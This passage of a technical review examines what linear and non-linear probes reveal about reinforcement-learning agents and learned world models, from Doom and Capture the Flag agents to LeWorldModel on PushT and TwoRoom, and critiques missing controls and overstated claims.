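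Some agents also had to predict a number, such as their distance from the platform. Others had to predict a category, such as which quarter of the pool they were in, which wall they were facing, or whether turning left or right would get them to a given direction sooner. To see how the categorical tasks had improved the final policies, Liu and Borisyuk trained an image classifier to sort pictures of the agents' routes into five types. It was right about 80% of the time, and over 90% of the time when it only had to separate routes that used spatial knowledge from those that didn't.

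Agents without auxiliary tasks often circled the pool at a fixed distance from the walls until they ran into the platform, and many still did so late in training. Agents with categorical tasks almost entirely stopped circling and usually took more direct routes, but more of them got stuck near their starting points early in training.

Liu and Borisyuk examined individual units in a layer that both the policy and the auxiliary outputs depend on. They scored each unit on how strongly its activity depended on the agent's location and, separately, on the direction the agent was facing. All the prediction tasks raised direction scores compared with agents trained without auxiliary tasks, and tasks about heading raised them most. Among the categorical tasks, naming the current quarter of the pool produced the highest location scores. Agents with higher direction scores tended to take direct routes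 more often. Location scores were less closely linked to direct routes, perhaps because the platform never moves and heading south-east takes an agent much of the way there.

But the researchers recorded each agent on its own routes, so some of the difference in scores may come from how the agents moved and not from what their networks encoded. If an agent always circles the pool the same way round, it faces the same direction each time it passes a given spot, so a unit that responds only to direction will also seem to respond to location.

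### The missing control

An accurate head shows that the shared layers can encode what the head predicts, but not that the agent would have learned to encode it from reward alone. The Doom agent trained without the head might have encoded enemies poorly, as Lample and Chaplot suspected, or encoded them well but failed to learn when to fire.

The control is to train a second agent without the head, run both agents on the same frames, and fit the same kind of probe for visible enemies to each agent's activations. Suppose the probe has an AUC of 95% on the agent trained with the head. An AUC of 93% on the other agent would mean that training on reward alone produces nearly as much of this information, while an AUC of only 60% would mean that most of it came from training with the head.

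Lample and Chaplot didn't run this control. Mirowski and colleagues ran their position decoder on agents with and without heads, but those agents also differed in other ways, and they never probed an agent without heads for depth or familiar places. The water-maze study comes closest because its agents differed only in their auxiliary tasks, but its analysis scored units one at a time instead of fitting a probe for the labels, so it could miss information spread across several units. Allchin ran the control in the divisibility tasks.

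*SkyNet* (Haile, 2026) fitted the same probes to agents with and without auxiliary heads in Skyjo, a card game in which many cards lie face down. The heads learned to predict the winner and the final ranking. A linear probe recovered the number of face-down cards with an r² of 0.75 without the heads and 0.85 with them. For the total value of the opponent's hidden cards, r² was below 0 without the heads and 0.17 with them. However, the agent with heads also had an added code for which player's viewpoint to take, and its higher scores come from activations that include this code. In activations taken before the network added the code, r² for the hidden cards' value was also below 0, so training with the heads wasn't enough by itself to let the probe recover that value.

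In *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) probed agents trained without depth or place-recognition heads. They trained some agents to find a named object and others to reach given coordinates, all in simulated rooms. They then made all the agents follow the same routes, recorded in advance by a person, which avoids the problem in the water-maze study. Their probes were sets of decision trees, which can pick up non-linear patterns.

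In the better of the two object-finding agents, a probe predicted whether the spot just ahead was free to walk on with an AUC of 75%, well above the result for the same network with an untrained recurrent layer. The probe for whether the agent had visited a location before also did better with the trained layer. An agent trained on reward can therefore learn something similar to what it would learn from the depth and place-recognition heads, although this agent's image layers had already been trained on labelled photographs. For one of the agents that navigated to coordinates, the probe predicted free space just as well when the recurrent layer was untrained.

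Dwivedi and colleagues also tested whether the agents used this information by fixing the most relevant units at their average values. In the object-finding agent, fixing the units for free space made routes less efficient but, surprisingly, made the agent succeed more often. In an agent that navigated to coordinates, fixing 50 such units out of 512 had almost no effect. That agent either didn't need the information or had copies of it in other units.

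## Agents trained to predict: question answering and learned simulators

The heads in the Doom and maze agents learned from labelled facts, so their accuracy might come entirely from the labels. Das and colleagues gave their agents no such labels. They trained some agents to predict what they would see next, then tried to decode facts about the room from each agent's state.

### Two ways to predict an image

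The room is L-shaped and contains objects of 50 kinds, such as chairs, teddies and helicopters, in 10 colours. The agent sees the room in the first person and earns a point the first time it visits each object. Once it has visited them all, every object is worth a point again. The episode ends after 900 steps, or 30 seconds. The agent has no obvious reason to remember the objects' colours, since it earns points just by visiting them.

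All the agents choose their actions from the state of an LSTM. One agent learns from reward alone. Two others also have a simulation network, a second LSTM that starts from a copy of the agent state. It receives the actions the agent takes next, up to 16 of them, but no new images. A loss then compares its output with what the agent went on to see, and the errors adjust the agent as well as the simulation network. The two predictive agents use different losses:

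- Action-conditional contrastive predictive coding (CPC) trains a classifier. Given the simulation network's output and the features of an image, the classifier has to tell whether the agent really saw that image at that moment or whether the image comes from another episode.
- SimCore trains an image generator. Given the simulation network's output, the generator has to assign a high probability to the pixels of the image the agent really saw.

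The question decoder is another LSTM, which receives the question at each of 12 steps before it answers. Das and colleagues scored the answers at the end of the episode, when the relevant object might have been out of view for a long time.

They added two comparisons. One agent received blank images, so its decoder could only exploit patterns in the questions, such as a most common answer. Another agent had no block between decoder and agent, so the labelled answers trained its LSTM too, as they would with an auxiliary head. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

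| Question | Blank images | Reward only | CPC | SimCore | No block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What shape is the blue object? | 4 | 4 | 6 | 72 | 96 |
| What colour is the chair? | 10 | 10 | 8 | 81 | 81 |
| Is there a cushion? | 63 | 54 | 64 | 72 | 60 |
| How many chairs are there? | 24 | 34 | 39 | 39 | 45 |
| How many blue objects are there? | 24 | 38 | 39 | 57 | 57 |
| What is the blue object near the chair? | 4 | 4 | 6 | 30 | 41 |
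| What colour is the chair near the table? | 9 | 9 | 10 | 59 | 72 |
| All nine types | 29 | 31 | 32 | 60 | 63 |

The other two types compare numbers, as in "are there the same number of tables as chairs?" On these, SimCore beat the blank-image agent by only 7 and 3 points. Das and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that every agent did better than the blank-image agent. The agent trained on reward alone only matched the blank-image agent on five of the nine types and did worse on "is there a cushion?"

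A weak decoder might miss information that is present, so they also varied the number of steps the decoder takes. Accuracy with SimCore rose up to 12 steps and then fell, while accuracy with the reward-only agent stayed at chance for every number of steps. They repeated the colour question in a different simulated room with the same settings, and SimCore again did much better than the other two.

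They also checked whether the decoder had merely memorised combinations of colour and shape. For example, they withheld blue tables from its training but still showed it blue cars and green tables. The SimCore agent's decoder did somewhat worse on the withheld combinations than on familiar ones, but still far better than chance. This suggests that the agent state encodes colour and shape at least partly separately.

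### What blocking the decoder makes possible

On the shape question, accuracy was 4% after training on reward, 72% after SimCore's prediction loss was added, and 96% when the labels could also train the agent. In the first two cases, the questions were blocked from influencing the agent, so the rise from 4% to 72% must come from learning to predict. A labelled head would have produced only a figure like 96%, which doesn't show whether accuracy would have been 4% or 72% without the labels' influence on the agent.

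Part of that effect could be indirect. The agents chose their own routes, and both predictive agents collected more reward than the reward-only agent, so they may have seen the objects more often. But better exploration alone doesn't explain SimCore's result, because the CPC agent had the same advantage and its decoder still did no better than chance on shapes.

The classifier's loss may have failed where the generator's worked because its task is too easy. The classifier may be able to pick out the true image by encoding only that some object is on the left, whereas a generator that gets the object's colour wrong is penalised at every pixel of the object. Das and colleagues made the task harder in several ways, including taking the false images from the same episode, but question-answering accuracy stayed at chance. The CPC agent had still learned something about the room, because a decoder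 could reconstruct a map of the room more accurately from its state than from the reward-only agent's.

The experiment doesn't show whether the agents use the information the decoder finds. All of them, including the reward-only agent, explored well, so the task doesn't require an easily decodable record of shapes and colours. Such a record also can't explain why the predictive agents explored better, since the CPC agent did so without one. Das and colleagues didn't test whether altering an agent's internal state would change its route. Other researchers later ran this kind of test on Hex and Sokoban agents.

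### Learned simulators and where reward comes in

The policy in these agents never consults the simulation network, which matters only through its effect on the LSTM. Other systems use their predictions to act. They contain a learned simulator, a network trained to predict the next state from the present state and an action. Researchers probed several of these in 2026, and reward plays a different part in each:

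| System | What trains the simulator | How the system acts |
|---|---|---|
| IRIS, DIAMOND | Predicting what comes next in Atari games | A reinforcement-learning agent learns inside the simulator |
| DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 | Prediction together with reward | A controller trained on reward |
| LeWorldModel | Prediction on recorded images and actions, with no reward | A search for actions whose predicted result resembles a goal image |

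LeWorldModel is therefore not a reinforcement-learning agent, but its results are relevant to agents because they test how much a probe score reveals about a system that acts on its predictions.

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed the world models IRIS and DIAMOND on Breakout and Pong. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 symbols and predicts the symbols that follow with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. DIAMOND generates the next frame by gradually removing noise from an image. Zhang took the right answers for the probes from the game console's memory.

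In Breakout, a linear probe recovered the ball's horizontal position with an r² of 0.85 from IRIS and 0.81 from DIAMOND, and its vertical position less well, with 0.58 and 0.57. The results for the paddle's position and the game score were above 0.99, but a probe on the raw pixels did about as well, so these results are weak evidence of what either network learned. For the ball's horizontal position, the probe on raw pixels scored −1.31 and the probe on an untrained network −1.21. Scores so far below 0 mean that both probes overfitted badly, so the comparison shows that the ball is easier to read from the trained networks, but not how much easier.

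In IRIS, the ball's position comes from compressing single frames, not from learning to predict. A probe for the position already scores 0.83 on the part that does the compression, and the transformer adds only 0.02. Zhang suggests that the transformer handles movement instead, which a probe for positions in single frames can't test.

Zhang also shifted IRIS's activations along the direction that the probe uses for the ball or the paddle. Larger shifts changed the predicted symbols more, with a correlation of about 0.97. Zhang takes this as confirmation that the simulator uses these directions, but the evidence is weak. A larger shift in almost any direction would probably change the predictions more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. Zhang also measured only how much the predictions changed. A stronger test would be to shift the ball's encoded position to the left and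 see whether the ball appears further left in the predicted frame, though this would still test only the simulator and not the agent that learns inside it.

### A perfect probe on a faulty simulator

A simulator can encode the present correctly and still predict the future badly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, therefore measured the two separately. Let s be the true state of the environment, r(s) the simulator's encoding of it, f the true effect of an action a, and f̂ the simulator's prediction of that effect. They call a simulator faithful if no two true states have the same encoding and if, for every state and action:

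f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

Encoding the present and then predicting should give the same result as encoding the real outcome. To test this, they gave each simulator a starting point and a list of actions and let it run without further observations. They computed the r² between its predicted states and the states it encoded from the real observations.

An artificial example shows why a probe can't replace this test. A planner for swinging up a pole on a moving cart used the true state as its encoding, and noise was added to its predictions. The planner's reward fell as the noise increased, but a linear probe for the state kept an r² of 1 at every noise level.

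They then trained DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on this task and two others, a pendulum and a two-jointed arm. When trained from pixels, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even though their predictions went wrong within a few steps. Probes recovered positions well in most cases, with errors 0–7% as large as those of a probe trained on shuffled answers. For velocities the errors were 3–22% as large, and simulators trained from pixels did clearly worse than those given the true state. Small velocity errors add up when a simulator runs on its own output. On the cart task, the pixel-trained simulators diverged from the true trajectory within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds.

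Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the policy and value networks of DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 may compensate for a poor simulator. LeWorldModel has neither network, and its predictions weren't accurate enough to earn much reward. However, they tested the predictions on random behaviour, chosen to cover many different states. A trained controller may rarely enter some of these states, and the simulator may be more accurate in the ones it usually visits.

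### PushT: similar probe scores, success from 49% to 93%

In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder that turns each image into 192 numbers, and a predictor that estimates the next image's numbers from the current ones and an action. If they had trained only on prediction error, the encoder could have reduced it to zero by giving every image the same numbers, a failure called collapse. To prevent this, they added a second loss, a regulariser that pushes the encoded images towards a bell-shaped spread in all directions.

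To act, the system needs an image of the goal. It then searches for a plan:

1. Draw random sequences of actions.
2. Predict the state in which each sequence would end, and measure its squared distance from the encoded goal image.
3. Keep the sequences that end closest to the goal and draw new ones around them.
4. Repeat, carry out the best plan, and start again from the new image.

A person supplies the goal, so nobody needs a probe to discover it. But the search minimises a distance between two lists of numbers, and this can favour the wrong plan even when the lists contain all the relevant information.

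Suppose the task is to push a block to a target, and the state consists of two numbers: the pusher's distance in centimetres from its place in the goal image, and the block's distance in centimetres from its target, multiplied by 0.1. Plan A leaves the block on target and the pusher 3 cm out of place. Plan B leaves the pusher in place and the block 10 cm off target. Plan A ends physically closer to the goal, at 3 cm rather than 10 cm. But measured in the state's numbers, plan A is 3 away and plan B is only 1 away, so the search picks plan B. A linear probe would still recover the block's distance exactly, by multiplying the second number by 10.

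Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, found a gap of this kind on PushT, a task in which the system must push a block into a given position on a flat surface. They compared LeWorldModel with versions trained with auxiliary heads. An inverse head predicts which action led from one state to the next. A goal-action head predicts which action a demonstrator took, given the current state and the goal. As in UNREAL, the heads' errors adjust the shared encoder, and the finished system acts without the heads.

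They fitted linear probes for the true state, the action between two states and the demonstrator's action. They also measured directly whether the predicted distances ranked plans correctly. For each of 30 pairs of start and goal, they drew 64 random plans, ran them in the real simulation, and calculated the rank correlation between predicted and true distance from the goal, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

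| Version | State r² | Action r² | Goal-action r² | Rank correlation | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 49.3% |
| With inverse head | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 64.0% |
| With four heads | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 71.3% |
| With inverse and goal-action heads | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 92.7% |
| Without regulariser | −6.14 | 0.14 | −0.67 | 0.03 | 2.0% |

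The version without the regulariser collapsed, and the probes detected this clearly. Among the other four versions, scores on each probe differed by at most 0.03, while success rates ranged from 49% to 93%. The best version had the highest or joint highest score on every probe, but the small margins did not indicate how much more often it would succeed.

The rank correlation explains only part of the difference. Adding the inverse head raised both success and the correlation, which went from 0.28 to 0.42. Adding the goal-action head then raised success by almost 29 points without improving the correlation. Late in the search, when only good plans were left, the correlation was close to zero for every version. Something else about the encoding must have changed, and Wang and colleagues don't identify it.

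The size of the gap also depends on how long the systems were trained. These figures are for systems that had gone through the training data once. After ten passes, the version with both heads reached 98.7%, against a published 96% for LeWorldModel. The heads seem to have helped the system learn a usable arrangement of the states sooner, more than they raised its final score. Wang and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance. The version with four heads is a poor test of its two additional heads, which predict reward and value, because their targets relied on the wrong coordinates.

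*Learning Intrinsic Dynamics* found a similar mismatch on the same task.

In *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026), probes recovered actions about equally well from two encoders, but planning succeeded less often with one of them.

Low prediction error does not guarantee good performance either. *VPFlow* (2026) compares simulators trained to predict their own next state with simulators trained to predict value. Those trained to predict the next state did so with between ten and a hundred million times less error, but performed no better on any of four datasets. On one, success fell from 79.2% to 0%. The cause was collapse, in which the state hardly varies and is therefore easy to predict.

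### TwoRoom: the position is there, but the planner overshoots

LeWorldModel did relatively poorly on its simplest test, TwoRoom, where a dot has to move between two rooms joined by a door. It reached about 87% of goals, against 97–100% for comparable methods. Its probe scores were as good as those of a method that planned better, so Maes and colleagues suspected that the predictor or the planning procedure caused the poor result, not the encoding.

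In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) rebuilt the system and reached the same conclusion. Linear probes recovered the dot's position with an r² of 0.9977 and the total movement command between two states with an r² of 0.93. The planner therefore had the information it needed in an accessible form.

Singh then compared three trained models on the same 50 episodes. The prediction error in the table is relative to assuming that nothing moves, so lower is better. The goals were images from 25 or 100 frames later in a recording:

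| Model | Prediction error | Success, 25 frames | Success, 100 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's earlier model | 0.829 | 78% | 54% |
| Model released by Maes and colleagues | 0.410 | 84% | 12% |
| Singh's corrected model | 0.116 | 94% | 20% |

More accurate models planned better when the goal was near, but the least accurate of the three was easily the best when the goal was distant. The other two tended to travel too far, and on average they finished farther from the distant goals than a policy of random actions did. Singh can't explain why. Accuracy may not be the cause, because the least accurate model was also the only one that used one frame of context instead of three.

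A high probe score also failed to reveal a serious mistake. For three training runs, Singh tested planning in a simplified copy of TwoRoom that looked almost the same to a person but produced very different encodings. Planning did worse there than random actions, but the position probe's score stayed at 0.99 because Singh computed it on frames from the real environment.

### Does a linear probe show a linear representation?

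Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a successful linear probe doesn't show that the network represents the variable as one of its main directions, although researchers often conclude that it does. A linear probe can recover almost any smoothly varying quantity from a network that computes enough random features of its input, even if the network has learned nothing about that quantity.

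They propose also using a reverse probe, which predicts all the activations from the variable. Its r² is the share of the variation in the activations that the variable accounts for linearly. In the block example, suppose the two distances vary independently and by the same amount. The block's distance then contributes 0.1² = 0.01 to the variance of the state, and the pusher's contributes 1. The ordinary probe for the block has an r² of 1, but the reverse probe's r² is 0.01/1.01, or about 1%.

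Kutluozen and colleagues tested this on small networks whose input depended on two known quantities. A linear probe recovered both quantities almost perfectly from an untrained network with about 100 units, but the reverse r² was only about 0.2 in wide untrained networks. Training a network to report the quantities raised the reverse r² to 0.99 with a penalty on large weights and 0.78 without it, although the ordinary probe was perfect in both cases.

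They also examined image models trained on large collections of pictures. In one, DINOv3, an ordinary probe for the positions of people and animals in a drawn scene had an r² of 0.88. The reverse r² was 0.18, against 0.02 for an untrained copy. Training had clearly made these positions account for more of the network's variation, but most of that variation still reflected something else or depended on the positions nonlinearly.

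This objection matters least for Das and colleagues, who used a non-linear decoder and made no claim about directions. Their reward-only agent also shows that the answers can't be decoded from just any large network. The objection matters more for Zhang, who claims that the simulators have approximately linear representations of the game. The comparison with an untrained network partly answers the worry about random features, despite the overfitting. But without a reverse probe, the results show only that the ball's position can be read out linearly, not that it is a main direction.

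The objection fits PushT well. The planner's distance depends on every direction in the state, and the directions that vary most usually affect it most, so parts of the state that a probe ignores can determine which plan the planner chooses. Wang and colleagues didn't run reverse probes, so it isn't known whether the block accounted for a larger share of the variation in the better versions.

By a rough calculation from Singh's TwoRoom figures, position can account linearly for at most 33% of the variance in one encoder's encodings and 17% in another's, although the position probe scored 0.998 and 0.997. Singh measured each encoding's effective rank, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of variance along its main directions, as 18.6 and 67.8 out of 192. Position consists of two numbers, so it can account linearly for no more variance than the two largest directions contain.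 With an effective rank of 18.6, the squared shares add up to 1/18.6 = 0.054, so two directions can hold at most 2 × √(0.054/2), or 33%, of the variance.

So position can be read almost perfectly from both encoders, but a linear function of position does not explain most of the variation in either. The remaining variation may still depend on position nonlinearly. Kutluozen and colleagues point out that a network can encode a variable faithfully along a curved surface, which a linear reverse probe would miss.

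## Capture the Flag: two hundred questions put to an agent's memory

DeepMind built UNREAL's pixel-control and reward-prediction heads into a much stronger agent two years later, and this time also fitted probes. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning (RL) to train the agent to play a team game, recorded its memory during play, and tested how well linear probes could recover 200 facts about the game. They concluded that the agent had acquired these concepts "purely through RL-based training". Their experiments don't establish this, because every agent they trained also had the auxiliary heads.

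### The game and the agent

Capture the Flag is a mode of the shooter Quake III. Two teams start in bases at opposite ends of a map, each with its own flag. To score, a player has to touch the opponents' flag, carry it home and run into their own flag, which must be in its base. Players can tag opponents, which sends them back to their base after a delay. A tagged carrier drops the flag, and it stays where it fell until someone touches it. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. A program generates the maps at random, so an agent can't memorise where the bases are.

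The agent's name is FTW, short for "For The Win". Fifteen times a second it receives an image of 84 by 84 pixels from its own viewpoint and chooses one of 540 actions. It has two LSTMs that run at different speeds:

1. Convolutional layers turn the image into features.
2. The fast LSTM updates at every step, using these features and the previous action and reward.
3. The slow LSTM updates only once every 5 to 20 steps, from the activations of the fast one.
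4. The slow LSTM outputs a forecast for a list of numbers, and the fast LSTM outputs a version that takes the latest images into account. Training penalises differences between the two.
5. The policy, the value function and the pixel-control head all work from a random sample of the fast LSTM's version.

The agent also has an external memory, where it can store records and retrieve them later in the game.

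Jaderberg and colleagues fitted their probes to the activations of the two LSTMs. Since the policy works from the sampled list, it may not receive every fact that a probe recovers from the LSTMs at that step.

### Thirteen rewards and a population of thirty

Winning comes too late to guide an agent's individual actions. With FTW's discount factor of 0.99, a reward ten seconds (150 steps) away counts for 22% of its value. At the start of a game, the final reward is 4,500 steps away and counts for almost nothing. When Jaderberg and colleagues rewarded an agent only for the final result, it didn't learn to play.

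They therefore gave FTW rewards for 13 events, such as picking up the flag, tagging an opponent or conceding a capture. Quake's scoring gives a player 6 points for a capture, 5 for a teammate's capture, 2 for tagging an opponent who has the flag, 1 for each of three other events, and nothing for the remaining seven. Each FTW agent instead has its own table of rewards. The researchers fixed the sign of every entry, positive for events that help the agent's team and negative for events that hurt it, and drew the starting sizes at random.

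These tables evolve during training. Thirty agents train in parallel, playing two against two, mostly with and against agents of similar skill. The training program occasionally compares two agents and, if one is clearly weaker, replaces its network, reward table and training settings with copies of the other's. Most copied values then have a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%. Over about 450,000 games, reward tables that lead to more wins should spread through the population.

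The finished agents won more often than strong human players. In a tournament, teams of two FTW agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than teams of two people.

### Forty questions at five moments

Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do I have the flag?", and took the correct answers from the game engine. They asked each question about five moments, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, for a total of 200 questions.

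For each question they fitted a logistic probe to 4.5 million game situations, equivalent to 1,000 full games from one player's viewpoint. They used balanced regression, which gives the "yes" and "no" cases equal total weight even when one is rare. To score a probe, they split the data into three parts and tested it on each part after fitting it on the other two. They kept every game within a single part because a random split would have put nearly identical neighbouring frames in both the training and test data, and a probe could have scored well by memorising them.

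The probe for "both flags are stray" had an AUC of 91% on FTW and 70% on a baseline agent. The baseline had a single LSTM and had learned by playing against copies of itself with Quake's default points. Jaderberg and colleagues cite this result as an example of how well FTW encodes the past.

But the questions cover only the near past and future. If a frame is one of the agent's 15 observations per second, 20 frames last only 1.3 seconds, and many of the facts stay true for much longer. Suppose the agent carries the flag for 150 steps at a time. The answer to "Will I have the flag in 20 steps?" is then also "yes" for 150 steps, and the agent is already carrying the flag during 130 of them. A probe that detects only whether the agent has the flag now would catch 87% of the true cases. So a high score on a question about the future doesn't show that the agent forecasts anything. OpenAI researchers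 later decoded longer-term plans from their Dota 2 agent.

### How often a 91% probe is right

The chance that a positive prediction from the probe is correct depends on how often both flags are stray, but the probe's AUC of 91% does not.

To get a "yes" or a "no", we have to choose a cut-off for the score. If the scores for moments when both flags are stray and for all other moments follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUC of 91% can catch 83% of the true cases while raising false alarms in 17% of the others. Suppose both flags are stray 2% of the time. For 10,000 steps of play, the numbers are:

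| | FTW, AUC 91% | Baseline, AUC 70% |
|---|---|---|
| True cases caught, out of 200 | 166 | 128 |
| False alarms, out of 9,800 | 1,666 | 3,528 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 9% | 3.5% |

Even with the better probe, ten out of eleven alarms are false. If a stricter cut-off limited false alarms to 1% of the other moments, about 40% of the probe's alarms would be right, but it would catch only a third of the true cases.

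The agent state contains information about stray flags, because an alarm raises the probability that both flags are stray from 2% to 9%. But saying that the agent "knows" when both are stray would be misleading if it implied that the agent can reliably tell. The policy may still benefit from such weak evidence, since it can make an action slightly more probable without deciding whether both flags are stray.

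As with UNREAL's reward head, the balanced fitting inflates the probe's probabilities for rare events, so they need the same correction.

### Single neurons, clusters and remembered entrances

The probes combine all the activations, but some facts could be read from just one neuron. To find these neurons, Jaderberg and colleagues recorded 100 games against one of Quake's scripted bots. For each fact, they fitted a rule that answers "yes" or "no" depending on which side of a threshold one neuron's activation falls. If the rule was right on more than 97% of steps, they called the neuron distinctly selective. FTW had four such neurons and the baseline had two.

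One of FTW's neurons was active when the agent's teammate held the flag. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), DeepMind's summary for general readers, also mentions one that responded when opponents took the agent's own flag.

The 2018 paper describes the teammate neuron as active "if and only if" the teammate has the flag. The 97% threshold is a little looser, since it allows errors on up to 135 steps, or nine seconds, of a game. Always answering "no" would also pass the threshold for any fact that is true less than 3% of the time. This probably doesn't explain the teammate neuron's accuracy, because good teams carry flags often. Jaderberg and colleagues also plotted the activity of selective neurons separately for each situation, which is better evidence than accuracy alone.

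After 45,000 games, a probe could already recover the fact from many neurons together, but a single neuron encoded it only after about 200,000 games. A search limited to single neurons would have missed it for much of training.

The agent first encoded facts about its own base, then about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later about tagging and its teammate. Jaderberg and colleagues point out that knowledge immediately useful for handling flags came first. The order may also reflect what the agent experienced, since an agent that rarely leaves its base has little chance to learn about the opponents' base.

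The researchers also used t-SNE, which arranges data points on a plane so that similar ones lie close together. Each point was the agent's internal state at one moment, coloured by the situation in the game. The points clustered by who held the flags, what kind of room the agent was in and whether it was waiting to re-enter the game after a tag. The baseline's clusters were much less clear. These plots show which situations produce similar internal states, but the states may be similar just because the situations look alike on screen.

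The external memory provides a different kind of evidence because the agent retrieves the records itself, so no decoder is needed. Jaderberg and colleagues mapped where the agent was when it stored the records it later retrieved most often. Early in a game on a new map, it mainly retrieved records from along its path. Once it had found both bases, it mostly retrieved records from their entrances. This pattern held across 1,000 maps after correcting for how often random retrieval would pick each place.

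The entrances are sensible places to remember because every capture requires a trip between the two bases. But the maps show only which records the agent retrieved, not how they affected its route. To test that, researchers could swap the records for the two entrances and see whether the agent takes a wrong turn.

### Did reward alone teach these concepts?

Nobody trained FTW on the 200 questions, so the probes' labels can't have put the answers there. This avoids the main problem with the enemy-detection head in Doom. But FTW learned from more than its rewards, and so did every agent that Jaderberg and colleagues compared with it. In the table, "flags" is the average number of captures in a simplified game without opponents, for which these agents hadn't trained:

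| Agent | Reward | Plays with and against | Recurrent memory | UNREAL's heads | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Final result only | Itself | One LSTM | Yes | – |
| Self-play with game points | Quake's default points | Itself | One LSTM | Yes | 9 |
| Population with game points | Quake's default points | Population | One LSTM | Yes | 14 |
| FTW without the slow LSTM | Evolved table | Population | One LSTM | Yes | 23 |
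| FTW | Evolved table | Population | Fast and slow LSTMs | Yes | 37 |

None of these comparisons separates the effect of the reward from the effect of the heads. The 91% and 70% for stray flags come from the last and second rows, and those two agents differ in their rewards, opponents and memory, but not in whether they have the heads. FTW also has a penalty for differences between its slow and fast LSTMs, which favours an agent state that changes predictably. The version without the slow LSTM lacks this penalty, but the main probe comparison doesn't include that version. It covers FTW at several stages of training, an untrained copy of FTW and the self-play agent with game points.

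The heads might help an agent encode facts that the heads themselves never learned to predict. Learning to generate images helped Das and colleagues' agent encode object shapes, and Haile's heads helped to a smaller degree with face-down cards in Skyjo. But Das and colleagues' other predictive loss barely helped with shapes.

Reward alone may not have been enough. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019), linear probes did poorly compared with the study's baselines when applied to agents trained for 50 million frames with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The paper describes these results as preliminary, and simple Atari agents may not need to encode as much about their games as a Capture the Flag player does.

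The self-play agent rewarded only for the final result had the auxiliary heads but barely learned to play. Probing it would have given a rough idea of what the heads contribute without much help from reward, but it may rarely have reached the situations the questions are about. A better control would be to train FTW without the heads and fit the same 200 probes to both versions, using the same recorded games.

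### What the screen already shows

Jaderberg and colleagues don't include a probe on the raw pixels, which would have been another important comparison. The untrained copy of FTW shows how much information random layers pass on, but not how easily a probe could read the answers from the image itself.

Some of the answers may be very easy to read from the screen. Each player's screen displays the status of the flag. On indoor maps, the red team's base is red, the blue team's base is blue, empty rooms are grey and narrow corridors are yellow, so a linear probe on the pixels could probably identify the type of room from colour alone.

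Jaderberg and colleagues' own analysis of a selective neuron, which encodes whether an opponent holds the flag, supports this concern. They measured how sensitive the neuron was to small changes in each pixel. In one sequence, it was first sensitive to the opponent with the flag, and then to the information displayed on the screen once the agent's team had tagged that opponent and recovered the flag. So the neuron may partly copy a display that shows every player the same information.

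The agent can also detect events from its rewards, since the fast LSTM receives the previous reward as an input. If the evolved table gives a teammate's pickup its own value, the network can identify the pickup from that value even when the teammate is out of sight. The teammate neuron could then turn on when this value arrives and off when the value for a capture does. It would still be a useful memory, but the agent wouldn't have had to infer the event from the scene.

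In a later DeepMind project, *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021) trained simulated humanoids to play two against two. They repeated this kind of probing and included the kind of baseline missing from Capture the Flag, logistic regression on the raw observations. Their players receive positions and velocities instead of images, so the baseline doesn't show what could be read from the pixels in Capture the Flag.

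### What the reward table says about goals

The probes can show that the agent encodes that an opponent is ahead and a flag is in the next room, but not which of the two matters more to it. The reward table is better evidence of that, because it lists how much each event counted in training.

Jaderberg and colleagues tracked three of the 13 entries. The reward for picking up the opponents' flag was large early in training and later fell. The reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture both doubled. Towards the end of training, the agents spent more time defending their own base, which fits the larger penalty.

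The table matters because changing the rewards can change which action is best. Suppose the agent can tag an opponent in one second (15 steps) or pick up the flag in four (60 steps), and consider only the reward for whichever it does first. If a pickup earns 3 and a tag earns 1, then with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the pickup is worth 3 × 0.99⁶⁰ = 1.64 and the tag 1 × 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86. If the pickup reward is halved and the tag reward doubled, the pickup is worth 0.82 and the tag 1.72, so the tag becomes the better choice. Probes for the opponent and the flag could have exactly the same scores in both cases.

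In DeepMind's summary, Jaderberg and colleagues write that the evolved rewards let agents generate "their own internal goals, such as capturing a flag". This overstates what the agents do. People chose the 13 events and the sign of each reward, and changes of 20% can't turn a reward into a penalty. They also present winning as the only signal the agents learn from, but it isn't one of the 13 events, so FTW never receives a reward for it. Wins affect only which agents the training program copies.

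The reward table also doesn't directly show what the trained agent pursues. On indoor maps, the opponents' flag starts each game in a room of the opponents' colour. An agent that had learned to head for that colour would collect many of the same rewards as one that had learned to head for the flag. Researchers could tell the two apart by putting the flag in a grey room.

Even the changes in the table are hard to interpret. An agent that copies a stronger one takes its network, rewards and training settings together, so a reward can spread because it belongs to an agent with a good network, even if the reward itself makes no difference. The evolved table as a whole does seem to help. The population agent with Quake's default points captured 14 flags in the simplified game, and the otherwise similar agent with evolved rewards captured 23.

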